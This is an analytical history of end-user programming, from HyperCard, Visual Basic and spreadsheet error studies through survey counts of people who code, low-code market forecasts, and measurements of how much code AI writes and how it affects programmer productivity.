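When someone clicks the button, HyperCard multiplies the two numbers and puts the answer in the third box. The script reads almost like English, but the user has to decide when the calculation should happen, which a spreadsheet user never has to do. If one of the numbers changes and nobody clicks the button, the old answer stays on the card.

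HyperCard was immediately popular. Within a few months there were several books about it and a 50-disk collection of free stacks. The car maker Renault ran an inventory system on it, and the creators of the adventure game *Myst* built the original version in it. In January 1993 the Macintosh press wrote of "many millions" of users who had got it free with their computers, according to Low End Mac's *Apple's Revolutionary HyperCard*. That figure is for owners, who could browse other people's stacks without making their own. There seems to be no count of those who wrote scripts.

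Giving HyperCard away also caused problems. In 1990 Apple handed it to its software subsidiary, Claris, and began charging for the new version. New Macintoshes came with a version for viewing stacks, which at first hid the tools for making them and later left them out. Macintosh owners had lost their nearest equivalent to the Commodore 64's built-in BASIC. Claris could not make the product profitable. HyperCard also never got proper built-in colour, and many authors moved to rival tools. History of Information's *Apple Introduces Bill Atkinson's HyperCard* says that Steve Jobs discontinued it when he returned to Apple in 1997, but Apple issued a last update in 1998 and sold copies until March 2004. Apple never made a version for Mac OS X.

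### Visual Basic

Visual Basic also began as a tool for ordinary users. In the late 1980s the software designer Alan Cooper created what he called a "shell construction set", with which each user of Microsoft Windows could put together a personal desktop. Microsoft bought it, combined it with BASIC and in 1991 released the result as a tool for making whole Windows programs. The user drew a window, placed buttons and text boxes on it, and wrote code for what should happen when someone clicked. The order form now looks like this:

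```
Sub cmdTotal_Click ()
    txtTotal.Text = Val(txtPrice.Text) * Val(txtQuantity.Text)
End Sub
```

`Val` turns the text in a box into a number. The code is about as short as the HyperTalk script, though it tolerates fewer mistakes from someone who has never programmed. Drawing the window replaced pages of C code that programmers otherwise had to write.

IEEE's *Visual BASIC* estimates that 3.5 million developers were using the language at its peak, between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s. In a passage quoted by DevClass from *Something Pretty Right*, his history of the language, Ryan Lucas claims that by 1998 it accounted for two-thirds of all business application programming on Windows PCs. Lucas is an admirer, and he wrote the history for Retool, which sells tools for building business applications. Nobody seriously doubts that Visual Basic was enormously popular, but it is less clear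 how many of the 3.5 million were end users. Many were professionals who liked a quicker way to work, and others were office workers who became their department's programmer without anyone planning it.

Cooper disliked what Microsoft had done with his design but later changed his mind. Slashdot's *Something Pretty Right* quotes him as saying that his own version would have made millions of people happier, but that Visual Basic "made hundreds of millions of people happier". If the estimate of 3.5 million developers is even roughly right, nearly all of those people were using programs that someone else had written.

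In 2002 Microsoft replaced Visual Basic with VB.NET, a similar-looking language that could not run the old programs unchanged. Lucas calls this an "unforced error", because Microsoft gave programmers no easy way to move their existing work across. Since they had to rewrite it anyway, they could just as well choose another language. Microsoft ended support for the last of the old versions in March 2005, according to Abort Retry Fail's *History of BASIC, Part 3*.

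HyperCard and Visual Basic both had plenty of users when their owners changed course, so their demise is poor evidence that people had lost interest in programming. The spreadsheet was safer because no single company controlled it. Nardi and Miller noted that most spreadsheet programs had nearly identical formula languages. When Lotus 1-2-3 overtook VisiCalc, and Microsoft's Excel later overtook Lotus, people could still use most of what they knew. A form of Visual Basic also survived in Excel. Microsoft added Visual Basic for Applications in 1993, and Office 2021 still included it.

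### Programming by demonstration

Excel can also write some of this code itself. The user turns on a recorder and does a task once, and Excel converts the actions into a Visual Basic program that repeats them. Researchers in the 1980s wanted to go further with programming by demonstration, in which the user works through one or two examples and the computer generalises from them to new cases.

The difficulty is that a few examples fit many different rules. Suppose a user changes "Ada Lovelace" to "Lovelace, A." and "Grace Hopper" to "Hopper, G.", and the computer must then convert "Ludwig van Beethoven". It could move only the last word to the front, or everything after the first word, and both rules fit the examples. The user can supply another example to correct a mistake, but only after noticing it.

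Nardi and Miller predicted in 1990 that such techniques were unlikely to help non-programmers much if they aimed at general programming. That was about right for more than two decades. The best-known success, an Excel feature called Flash Fill, was narrow. Since 2013 it has completed a column of names or dates from an example or two, but the results do not update when the original data change.

### How often spreadsheets are wrong

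End users' programs contain many errors. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected the evidence for decades. His paper *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) summarizes 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets on their own. On average, they made errors in 3.9 percent of cells.

That sounds tolerable until the cells feed into one another. If each cell has a chance *e* of being wrong, and the final answer depends on *n* cells, then

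chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The formula assumes that errors are independent of one another.

| Error rate per cell | 4 cells | 25 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 15% | 63% | 98% |

Audits of working spreadsheets fit this pattern. Panko lists 85 spreadsheets that auditors inspected closely, usually for several days each, and 94 percent contained errors. Most of the spreadsheets came from commercial auditing firms, whose clients may have had large or worrying ones, so the figure may not hold for simpler spreadsheets such as family budgets.

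Panko also cites four large collections of professional code inspections, which found errors in 1.9 to 3.7 percent of lines. Before testing, then, the professionals were only slightly more accurate than the amateurs. The bigger difference is in testing. In an earlier review, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), Panko reported that software developers spend about a third of their effort on formal testing, which reduces errors to between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of lines. People who build spreadsheets rarely test them systematically.

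One reason is that they see no need. Panko and a colleague had students build a spreadsheet and then estimate the chance that they had made a mistake. The median estimate was 10 percent, but 86 percent had made one. When the class heard this, well over half raised their hands to say they were probably among the 14 percent who had got it right.

In 2003 a trader's cut-and-paste mistake in a spreadsheet cost the power company TransAlta $24 million. The mistake misaligned the company's bids for power contracts, and the bids were binding. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) includes the case among 121 publicly reported failures since 1995, of which 71 were ordinary mistakes in writing formulas, typing data or moving it around. The collection cannot show how often spreadsheets fail, because it covers only failures that were publicly reported.

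Most errors do much less damage. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and asked the people who built them to confirm each suspected error. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. The other 16 had 117 between them, but 47 of these changed no result, often because the wrong cell happened to contain the same number as the right one. Most of the rest changed a result by less than 10 percent, though the largest changed one by more than $100 million. The builders had volunteered and had been asked to choose a spreadsheet they understood well, so spreadsheets in general are probably somewhat worse.

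Contrary to their expectations, Powell and his colleagues had the impression that organisations did not take the most care with the spreadsheets where the most was at stake. One of the best they saw helped a medical practice plan daily shifts for its doctors and nurses. A mistake in it would have done little harm, and someone would almost certainly have caught it. Some of the worst belonged to a large financial firm, which used them to calculate tax bills in the billions of dollars.

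## Coding lessons, low-code platforms and the count of people who program, 1995–2025

Boehm, Clark and colleagues (1995), in *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, forecast that the United States would have about 55 million end-user programmers by 2005. Barry Boehm was well known for his methods of estimating software costs, and researchers repeated the number for decades as evidence that ordinary people program. The paper proposed a new way to estimate the cost of software projects and hardly used the forecast, which was part of a sketch of the future market. Boehm and his colleagues thought a simple estimate would be enough for end users' programs, because these usually took hours or days to write.

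The paper predicted that growing computer literacy and competition between firms would lead users to develop most information-processing applications themselves. They would use what the paper called "application generators", including spreadsheets, query systems and simple planning or inventory systems. By this definition, a person could be an end-user programmer without ever using a programming language.

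### Where the 55 million came from

A footnote explains the calculation:

end-user programmers in 2005 = sum over all occupations of (workers expected in 2005 × share expected to program)

Boehm and his colleagues took the number of workers from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. To estimate the share who would be end-user programmers, they started from a 1989 census survey of how many people in each occupation used a computer, and extended it by judgement. They expected 17 million people to work in marketing and sales and put the share at 40 percent, which gives 6.8 million end-user programmers. For service occupations they took 10 percent of 25 million workers, or 2.5 million. The footnote works through only these two occupations, and the paper does not give the shares behind the other 45.7 million.

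The shares are the weak part of the calculation because they were originally shares of people who used a computer. In 1989, someone who only typed letters on a computer would have counted the same as someone who built financial models.

The result can be checked against a later government survey. In October 2003, surveyors asked employed Americans whether they used a computer at work and what they did on it. One question was "Do you do programming?" The totals below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005), and the figures for the two occupations come from an official table, *Percentage of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* (2005). All figures are in millions of people.

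| Occupation | Boehm's forecast for 2005 | Used a computer at work, 2003 | Used spreadsheets or databases, 2003 | Said they did programming, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 2.5 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Marketing and sales | 6.8 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| All occupations | 55 | 77 | 49 | 12.6 |

The forecast was far below the number of computer users and more than four times the number of people who said they programmed, but it was very close to the number of people who used spreadsheets and databases. That last number had risen from about 45 million in September 2001, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002), and at the same pace would have reached about 54 million by late 2005.

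The paper counted spreadsheets as application generators, so Boehm could fairly claim that his prediction came true. But the survey didn't distinguish people who wrote formulas from those who only typed figures into a colleague's spreadsheet. These figures can't test his stronger prediction, that users would develop most applications themselves, because they are counts of people, not applications.

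The figure of 12.6 million for programming has problems too. About 700,000 people in service occupations, a group that includes cooks, cleaners and security guards, said they did programming at work. The survey didn't define programming, so some of them may have meant setting up a machine. The figure also includes professional programmers.

### The revision, and how people misread it

Christopher Scaffidi, Mary Shaw and Brad Myers, then all at Carnegie Mellon University, re-examined the estimate in 2005. In their technical report, *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, they concluded that Boehm's figure estimated how many people used computers in businesses, and that it assumed constant rates of computer use. In the conference version, *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers* (2005), they instead criticised Boehm for using undocumented judgements to adjust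 for rising use.

Boehm's footnote fits the second account better because it mentions extrapolation. Whatever the adjustment was, it was too small to produce an accurate count of computer users. By 1993, two years before the paper appeared, 23.2 percent of service workers already used a computer at work, compared with the 10 percent that Boehm's team expected for 2005. Among sales workers the share was 44.5 percent, compared with an expected 40 percent.

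Scaffidi and his colleagues replaced the single number with projected 2012 sizes for several groups of American workers. The groups overlap, so adding their sizes would count some people more than once.

| Group | Projection for 2012 | For each professional programmer |
|---|---|---|
| People who use a computer at work | 90 million | 30 |
| People who use spreadsheets or databases at work | over 55 million | about 18 |
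| People who describe themselves as programmers | over 13 million | about 4 |
| Professional programmers | under 3 million | 1 |

The second row happened to repeat Boehm's number for a different group and a different year, so the two were easy to confuse. The technical report calls these spreadsheet and database users "potential end-user programmers". *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021) drops the word "potential" and counts all 55 million as end-user programmers.

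The choice of row also affects how small a minority professional programmers appear to be. Burnett and Scaffidi write in *End-User Development* that end users outnumber professional developers by 30 to 1. That ratio is correct if it counts everyone who uses a computer at work, and they present this group as the people who could take part in developing software. Only 13 million said they programmed, and subtracting the professionals leaves about 10 million amateurs, or between three and four for each professional.

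Shaw later came to dislike the label "end user programmer", calling it awkward and slightly dismissive in *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (2024) and using "vernacular programmers" instead.

### Campaigns to teach everyone

Boehm expected people to pick up end-user programming because their work required it. Others still wanted schools to teach it to everyone.

In 1999 Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, asked DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, to fund a project called Computer Programming for Everybody. He envisioned schools teaching programming, as distinct from the use of software, alongside reading, writing and arithmetic. He planned a course based on Python, better tools for beginners, and a community where users could help one another. DARPA funded only part of this, and the project soon lapsed. Python itself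 became one of the world's most popular languages and a common first language for students. Its success owed a lot to professionals and scientists, and no one has measured how much the project contributed.

Scratch, which Mitchel Resnick's group at MIT released in 2007, reached many more children. It descends from Papert's Logo, but children snap coloured blocks together instead of typing. To draw a square, a child puts a "move" block and a "turn" block inside a "repeat" block and sets the number of repeats to 4. The blocks fit together only in ways that make a valid program, so a misspelled word or a missing bracket cannot stop it from running. The child can still choose the wrong angle as easily as in Logo. More than 100 million people had registered by 2023, though some may have made only one project or just played other people's games.

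In 2012 Scaffidi and Christopher Chambers reported that Scratch users' shared projects contained less code over time and used a narrower range of programming concepts. Matias, Dasgupta and Hill, in *Skill progression in Scratch revisited*, repeated the analysis with all the projects from which the first study had taken its sample, and found that both the amount of code and the range of concepts increased over time. The later result deserves more weight because it does not depend on which users were sampled. But it applies only to children who kept sharing projects, who were probably the keenest.

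Code.org, an American non-profit, started the Hour of Code in December 2013 with the more modest aim of giving every pupil one hour of programming, usually through a puzzle or game, and showing that anyone could learn the basics. In a video, President Obama urged young people to program their phones as well as play on them. Code.org counted about 15 million participants in the first week.

In a 2016 study, Jie Du, Hayden Wimmer and Roy Rada tried the Hour of Code tutorials with American university students, whose attitudes to programming improved but whose skills did not change significantly. Code.org also wanted schools to offer full courses. By its own figures, about 60 percent of American public high schools offered a basic computer science course in 2024, but only about 6 percent of high-school students were taking one that year. The share who take one before leaving school is higher,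 because a student needs to take the course only once in four years. In 2025 Code.org turned its annual Hour of Code into an Hour of AI.

England went furthest towards making everyone learn to program. From September 2014 the national curriculum required pupils in schools that followed it to write and correct simple programs at ages 5 to 7, and to use at least two programming languages at ages 11 to 14. Pupils could give up serious study of the subject at 14. In the early 2020s about one in seven took the computer science examination at 16, and only about a fifth of those who took it were girls. The older information technology examination, which was mostly about using computers, had attracted many more girls before the government dropped it.

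These examination figures count the pupils who chose to specialise, but don't measure whether the rest learned enough to write a small program later. It's also too early to know whether compulsory lessons produce adults who program, because the first pupils to have had them from the age of five reached 16 only in 2025.

### Low-code forecasts

While the campaigns taught children to program, software companies again tried to reduce how much programming adults had to do. A low-code platform lets people assemble business applications from forms, diagrams and ready-made parts, with little written code. For example, an office manager who wants an application for holiday requests drags two date boxes onto a form and draws an arrow from the employee to the supervisor. The platform creates the screens, stores the requests and sends the e-mails. As with the CASE tools of the 1980s, the manager still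 has to specify the rules for difficult cases, such as who gets Christmas off when everyone has asked for it.

The market research firms Gartner, Forrester and IDC made the forecasts that sellers of these platforms often repeated. Most of the forecasts include a date and a number, so they look much easier to score than Martin's or Kemeny's.

In June 2011 Gartner predicted that "citizen developers" would build at least a quarter of new business applications by 2014. It defined a citizen developer as someone outside the computer department who makes applications for other people to use, but this definition didn't specify what counted as one application. Both a spreadsheet shared by three colleagues and an airline's booking system could qualify. If a company's staff made 30 shared spreadsheets in a year while its programmers finished 10 large systems, citizen developers would have built 75 percent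 of the applications by number and perhaps 1 percent by cost. There was no public count of either kind, so the forecast cannot be scored.

Gartner's best-known low-code forecast has the same fault. In November 2021, Gartner predicted that 70 percent of new applications in organisations would use low-code or no-code technology by 2025, up from less than 25 percent in 2020. (No-code products are meant to need no written code.) "Use" is also ambiguous, since professional programmers might write nearly all of an application and make a single form with a low-code tool. Checking either figure would require a survey that lists new applications and records how each was built. Without such a survey, neither the sellers who cite the 70 percent nor the critics who mock it can show that they are right.

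Gartner also forecast in December 2022 that people outside computer departments would make up at least 80 percent of the users of low-code tools by 2026, up from 60 percent in 2021. This could be checked if the sellers published who their users were. Even if the forecast came true, we would learn little about how common end-user programming had become, because the share can rise without many more outsiders using the tools. If 6 of 10 users were outsiders in 2021 and 8 of 10 were in 2026, the share would have reached 80 percent with only two more outsiders.

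IDC predicted in October 2018 that a new class of professional developers, who would work without writing custom code, would enlarge the developer population by 30 percent by 2024. Checking this requires knowing how many developers there were at the start. RedMonk's *Just how many darned developers are there in the world*, a 2017 article by another industry analyst firm, considered a world total of about 20 million but added that it could easily be far more. Even for the United States alone, a 2001 National Academies report listed estimates of the core information technology workforce that ranged from fewer than 2 million people to more than 3 million, because they used different definitions and data. That gap is larger than the 30 percent increase IDC predicted, so the forecast cannot be checked.

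Sales forecasts are easier to check. Forrester expected spending on low-code platforms to grow from $3.8 billion in 2017 to $21.2 billion in 2022, or about 41 percent a year. In 2024 it estimated the 2023 market at $13.2 billion, after growth of about 21 percent a year since 2019. That growth rate implies about $10.9 billion for 2022, roughly half the forecast. The later estimate also includes software for automating business processes, so the shortfall for low-code platforms alone may have been larger. At 21 percent a year, sales would pass $21.2 billion around the middle of 2026, three to four years late, compared with the year and a half that the 30 percent rule allows for a five-year forecast.

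Forrester's forecast was therefore too optimistic, although the market still grew by a fifth every year. Estimates of the market's size also differ. In December 2022 Gartner forecast sales of $26.9 billion for 2023, twice what Forrester later reported for that year, almost certainly because the two firms included different products. Neither figure separates work by amateurs from work by professional programmers, who also use low-code platforms to finish routine jobs faster, as data processing departments did with fourth-generation languages.

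### How many people write code

Government surveys avoid most of these problems because they ask a sample of people what they have done. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, has the longest record for many countries. Its *Computer skills in the EU27 in figures* (2012) reports that by 2011, 10 percent of people aged 16 to 74 had written a computer program and 43 percent had used simple formulas in a spreadsheet. Among those aged 16 to 24, the shares were 20 and 67 percent. The share of people aged 16 to 74 who had written a program varied widely between countries, and was 26 percent in Finland and 2 percent in Bulgaria.

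The 43 percent figure is probably the best evidence that ordinary users program, if writing formulas counts as programming. By the stricter test, nine out of ten Europeans had never written a program, almost fifty years after Kemeny and Kurtz ran the first BASIC program.

Eurostat now asks more narrowly whether people have written code in a programming language in the past three months. Its *EU girls excel in digital skills, but trail in coding* reports that 14.9 percent of internet users aged 16 to 19 had done so in 2025. Its figure for 2023 was 15.1 percent of the age group. The two figures may describe slightly different populations, since DBnomics' *Individuals' level of computer skills (2021 onwards)* (2024) shows that the dataset gives each activity as a percentage of both all individuals and recent internet users.

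At this age, the share of internet users and the share of the whole age group are almost the same, because nearly everyone is online. If 2 percent of teenagers were offline, 14.9 percent of internet users would be 14.6 percent of the age group. So coding among teenagers either stayed level or fell by about half a point in two years, even though the question would have counted code written in school lessons.

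The averages combine very different rates for males and females. In 2025, 19.8 percent of boys aged 16 to 19 had written code, compared with 10.0 percent of girls. The Lisbon Council's *Individuals who wrote code in a programming language by sex (2025)* gives Eurostat's figures for ages 16 to 29 as 19 percent of men and 9 percent of women, a similar gap. The girls' share had barely changed since 2023, when it was 9.9 percent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Digital skills rise among girls coding gap persists* (2025).

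Results for small countries can be unreliable. In Cyprus, boys led in 2023, with 6.3 percent against 1.7 percent of girls. Two years later, girls led by 4.3 percentage points, and Cyprus was the only EU country with data where they did. Chance variation among the small number of teenagers interviewed is a much more likely explanation than a real reversal of that size in two years.

Eurostat's release sets an upper limit on the share of adults who wrote code. Girls aged 16 to 19 were ahead of the general population in every activity it listed, by at least 0.4 percentage points. Since 10.0 percent of girls wrote code, at most 9.6 percent of internet users aged 16 to 74 did. Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026) reports that 94 percent of people had used the internet in the previous three months, so the limit is about 9 percent of everyone in that age range.

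National figures fit this. In Cyprus, 5.1 percent of people had written code in 2023. The Spanish statistics office, INE, found 8.9 percent in one survey round and 8.7 percent in another. Rates are similar outside Europe. In most countries that reported figures to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, fewer than one person in ten had recently written a program. In the American survey of 2003, 12.6 million people, or 9 percent of everyone in work, said they programmed.

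The 10 percent of 2011 and the 9 percent of 2025 don't show that coding has declined, because they cover different periods. The 2011 figure includes anyone who had ever written a program, even someone who copied out a BASIC exercise in 1985 and never tried again, while the 2025 figure includes only people who had written code in the previous three months. Eurostat's *Skills for the digital age* (2024) warns that a 2021 revision of its skills indicator allows only limited comparison with earlier years. Figures from Spain suggest that regular coding may even have become more common. In 2011, 12 percent of Spaniards had ever written a program, and many of them can't have been programming regularly. In the recent surveys, nearly 9 percent had written one within a few months.

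These percentages include people who write code for a living, so the share of end users who write code is even lower. In 2025, about 24 percent of EU internet users aged 16 to 74 had used advanced spreadsheet features to organise or analyse data, at least two and a half times as many as had written code.

A survey question about writing code may miss a growing share of the software people make for themselves. One in three Europeans used generative AI tools in 2025, according to Eurostat. Someone who asks such a tool for a program that splits household bills, and then uses it every month, has made software without writing code and could truthfully answer "no". If one in ten of those AI users had done something like this, they would be about 3 percent of the population, and the survey might have missed them all.

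## Forecasts that AI would write the code, 2021–2026

In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot, an AI tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. Over the next five years, several well-known people in the industry predicted that AI would take over writing code, and some gave dates. Newspapers often turned these predictions into a different claim, that programmers would disappear.

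### From suggested code to coding agents

Copilot used an AI model trained on a huge amount of existing code to predict what comes next. If a programmer typed a comment asking for a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, Copilot could suggest the whole function, which the programmer could accept, edit or ignore. Copilot did not run the code to see whether it worked. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a simple web server as fast as possible, and those with Copilot took 56 percent less time. Some of the researchers worked for GitHub or Microsoft, which sell Copilot, and the model's training data probably included many such servers.

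A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, gives a model tools and keeps it running until the job is done. If the programmer forgot the line that includes the last department in the COBOL salary report, a user could tell the agent that Support, the last department, is missing. The model produces a command to search the files, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result to the model. The model then produces an edit that adds the missing line and a test with two employees in Sales and one in Support. If the test fails, the model receives the error message and produces another edit, repeating this until the test passes or the agent needs an answer from the user.

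Compilers, fourth-generation languages and The Last One also produced code from shorter input, but they followed fixed rules, so the same input always gave the same program. Users had to write that input in an exact notation or choose from menus. An AI agent accepts ordinary English and can correct many of its own mistakes. It can also misread the request, and a program that passes its tests can still be wrong in ways they don't check.

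### Five forecasts

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Whose code or work | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Welsh, AI entrepreneur | January 2023 | Writing programs is "headed for extinction" | All but very specialised software | None |
| Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia | February 2024 | "everybody in the world is now a programmer" | Everyone | Already true |
| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | January 2025 | AI that can "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" | Meta and other companies working on this | "Probably" 2025 |
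| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code", then "essentially all" of it | Not stated | June to September 2025, then March 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do | Software engineers | July 2026 to January 2027 |

*Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, in Communications of the ACM, revisits Welsh's essay "The End of Programming". Welsh expected trained AI models to replace most programs, and AI to generate the simple programs that people still needed. AI does now generate a great many programs, but so far the world has far more conventional code than when Welsh wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a company report from June 2026, says that GitHub recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

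The analyst Joe McKendrick answered Welsh with an essay about the end of programming "as we know it — again". Slashdot's *Analyst Mocks the Idea That It's 'The End of Programming' Again* quotes his list of earlier movements that promised to automate programming or hand it to users, including CASE tools and 4GLs. He was right about the history, but a 4GL could not read a bug report and fix the bug, so its failure to replace programmers was weak evidence about what AI would do.

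Huang had already announced in May 2023 that "Everyone is a programmer now", because people only had to say something to the computer, as Fortune (2023) reported. As a statement about adoption, this was false, since only one in three Europeans used any generative AI tool even in 2025. In Dubai in February 2024, according to NVIDIA, he said that his industry's job was to create computing that "nobody has to program". Peter Elias had expected something similar in 1961. A month after Dubai, according to TechSpot, Huang told an interviewer that programming would not be essential "for you to be a successful person", which was already true long before AI.

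Zuckerberg made his forecast on Joe Rogan's podcast, and Fortune (2025) printed it. In a longer transcript on Sportskeeda, he goes on to predict, without giving a date, that AI engineers would eventually build "a lot of the code" in Meta's apps. "Mid-level engineer" has no agreed definition, but Anthropic usefully distinguishes beginners, who carry out tasks that someone else has specified, from more experienced engineers, who receive a goal and work out the approach. On the most open-ended tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up from about 26 percent in late 2025. Another copy of Claude judged success, so these rates may be off, but Zuckerberg's forecast seems to have been early by months rather than years. Under the 30 percent rule he had until about April 2026, so the forecast narrowly missed.

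In 2024 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, made a forecast that no outcome could prove wrong. According to Windows Central, he said it was "possible" that most developers would not be coding in 24 months "or some amount of time".

### How much of the code AI writes

Amodei's forecast is the most precise of the five. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whether he meant Anthropic's code, the leading companies' code or everyone's.

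Companies have since published figures, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, includes several of them. One figure is based on pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review before they join the main code.

| Organisation | What the count covers | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | New code | Late 2024 | Over 25% |
| Anthropic | Code merged into its codebase | Before February 2025 | Low single digits |
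| Microsoft | Code in some projects | April 2025 | 20–30% |
| Google | New code, approved by engineers | April 2026 | 75% |
| A mid-sized software company | Pull requests labelled as AI-written | April 2026 | About 90% |
| Anthropic | Code merged into its codebase | May 2026 | Over 80% |

Even the later of Amodei's two dates for AI writing 90 percent of code, September 2025, was too early. The 30 percent rule extends it by less than two months, and Google was still at 75 percent seven months after the deadline. Anthropic's leaders have said that AI writes 90 percent or more of their company's code, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, and the company's stricter count in May 2026 was lower. Other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines, so people may have typed very few of them.

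The rest of the industry was further behind. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, noted in February that Claude Code wrote about 4 percent of the commits on GitHub. Other AI tools wrote some of the rest, but AI was almost certainly not writing "essentially all" of the world's code a month later.

Still, the forecast was much more accurate than people who mocked it in September 2025 believed. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from a few percent to over 80 percent in about fifteen months, the fastest change since FORTRAN reached half of its small market in a year. Anyone who predicted in early 2025 that little would change was much further off. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed roughly as he expected, but that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code".

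### Why lines of code are a poor measure of work

Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines of code a day. With an AI agent she still writes those 100, and the agent adds 400 lines of charts and small tools that she would not otherwise have made. AI now writes 80 percent of her code, but it has replaced none of her work. An agent may also write all of a program while the programmer spends as much time as before on deciding what it should do and checking the result.

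The problem dates back to the compiler. If code is measured in machine instructions, the compiler wrote all of the 47-statement FORTRAN program from 1957, though the programmer had spent four hours on it and still had to debug it.

Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, tried to work out how much more research such an increase might allow. In his simplest model,

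research output is multiplied by *M* to the power of *β*

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If *M* is 8 and *β* is one half, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough figure Kwa takes from an earlier experiment, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and output rises about 2.1 times. After allowing for such problems, he thought 2.5 a reasonable estimate.

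This is more than the doubling that Fred Brooks's arithmetic allows if coding takes up half of every project. In Kwa's model, researchers can use extra code in place of other work, for example by trying ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. He points out that if code and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, the amount of code could only double as well. An eightfold increase means that Anthropic's staff have changed how they work, that much of the new code is longer or less useful than the old, or probably both.

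More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code than others but did not release as much new software.

### METR's 2025 trial

Researchers can time people on real jobs instead of counting lines of code. Becker, Rush and colleagues did this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

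Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Random assignment matters because programmers who choose for themselves may save AI for the easiest jobs. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

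The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result. The last column applies each figure to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | A 100-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
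| Programmers' belief after the study | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

AI slowed the programmers down, although they believed it had sped them up. The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 2 to 39 percent. The programmers misjudged AI's effect even though they could generally tell which tasks would take longer.

The recordings show that with AI the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting, checking output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown: the programmers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. When AI was allowed,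 the programmers also produced 47 percent more lines of code for each hour of expected work, so a manager counting lines would have seen a large improvement.

Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. Long after the models had changed, people were still citing it as proof that AI does not help programmers.

### From a slowdown to a speed-up

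METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. This time the original group took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (range 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new recruits 4 percent less (range 15 percent less to 9 percent more), so neither result was conclusive. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall, and 12 percent on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help substantially.

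By then, many programmers refused to take part in the experiment because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The missing tasks were likely the ones where AI saved the most time, so METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one.

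Studies inside companies support this. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. Those who adopted coding agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted through the four-month study. These engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the gain was beyond what Copilot provided.

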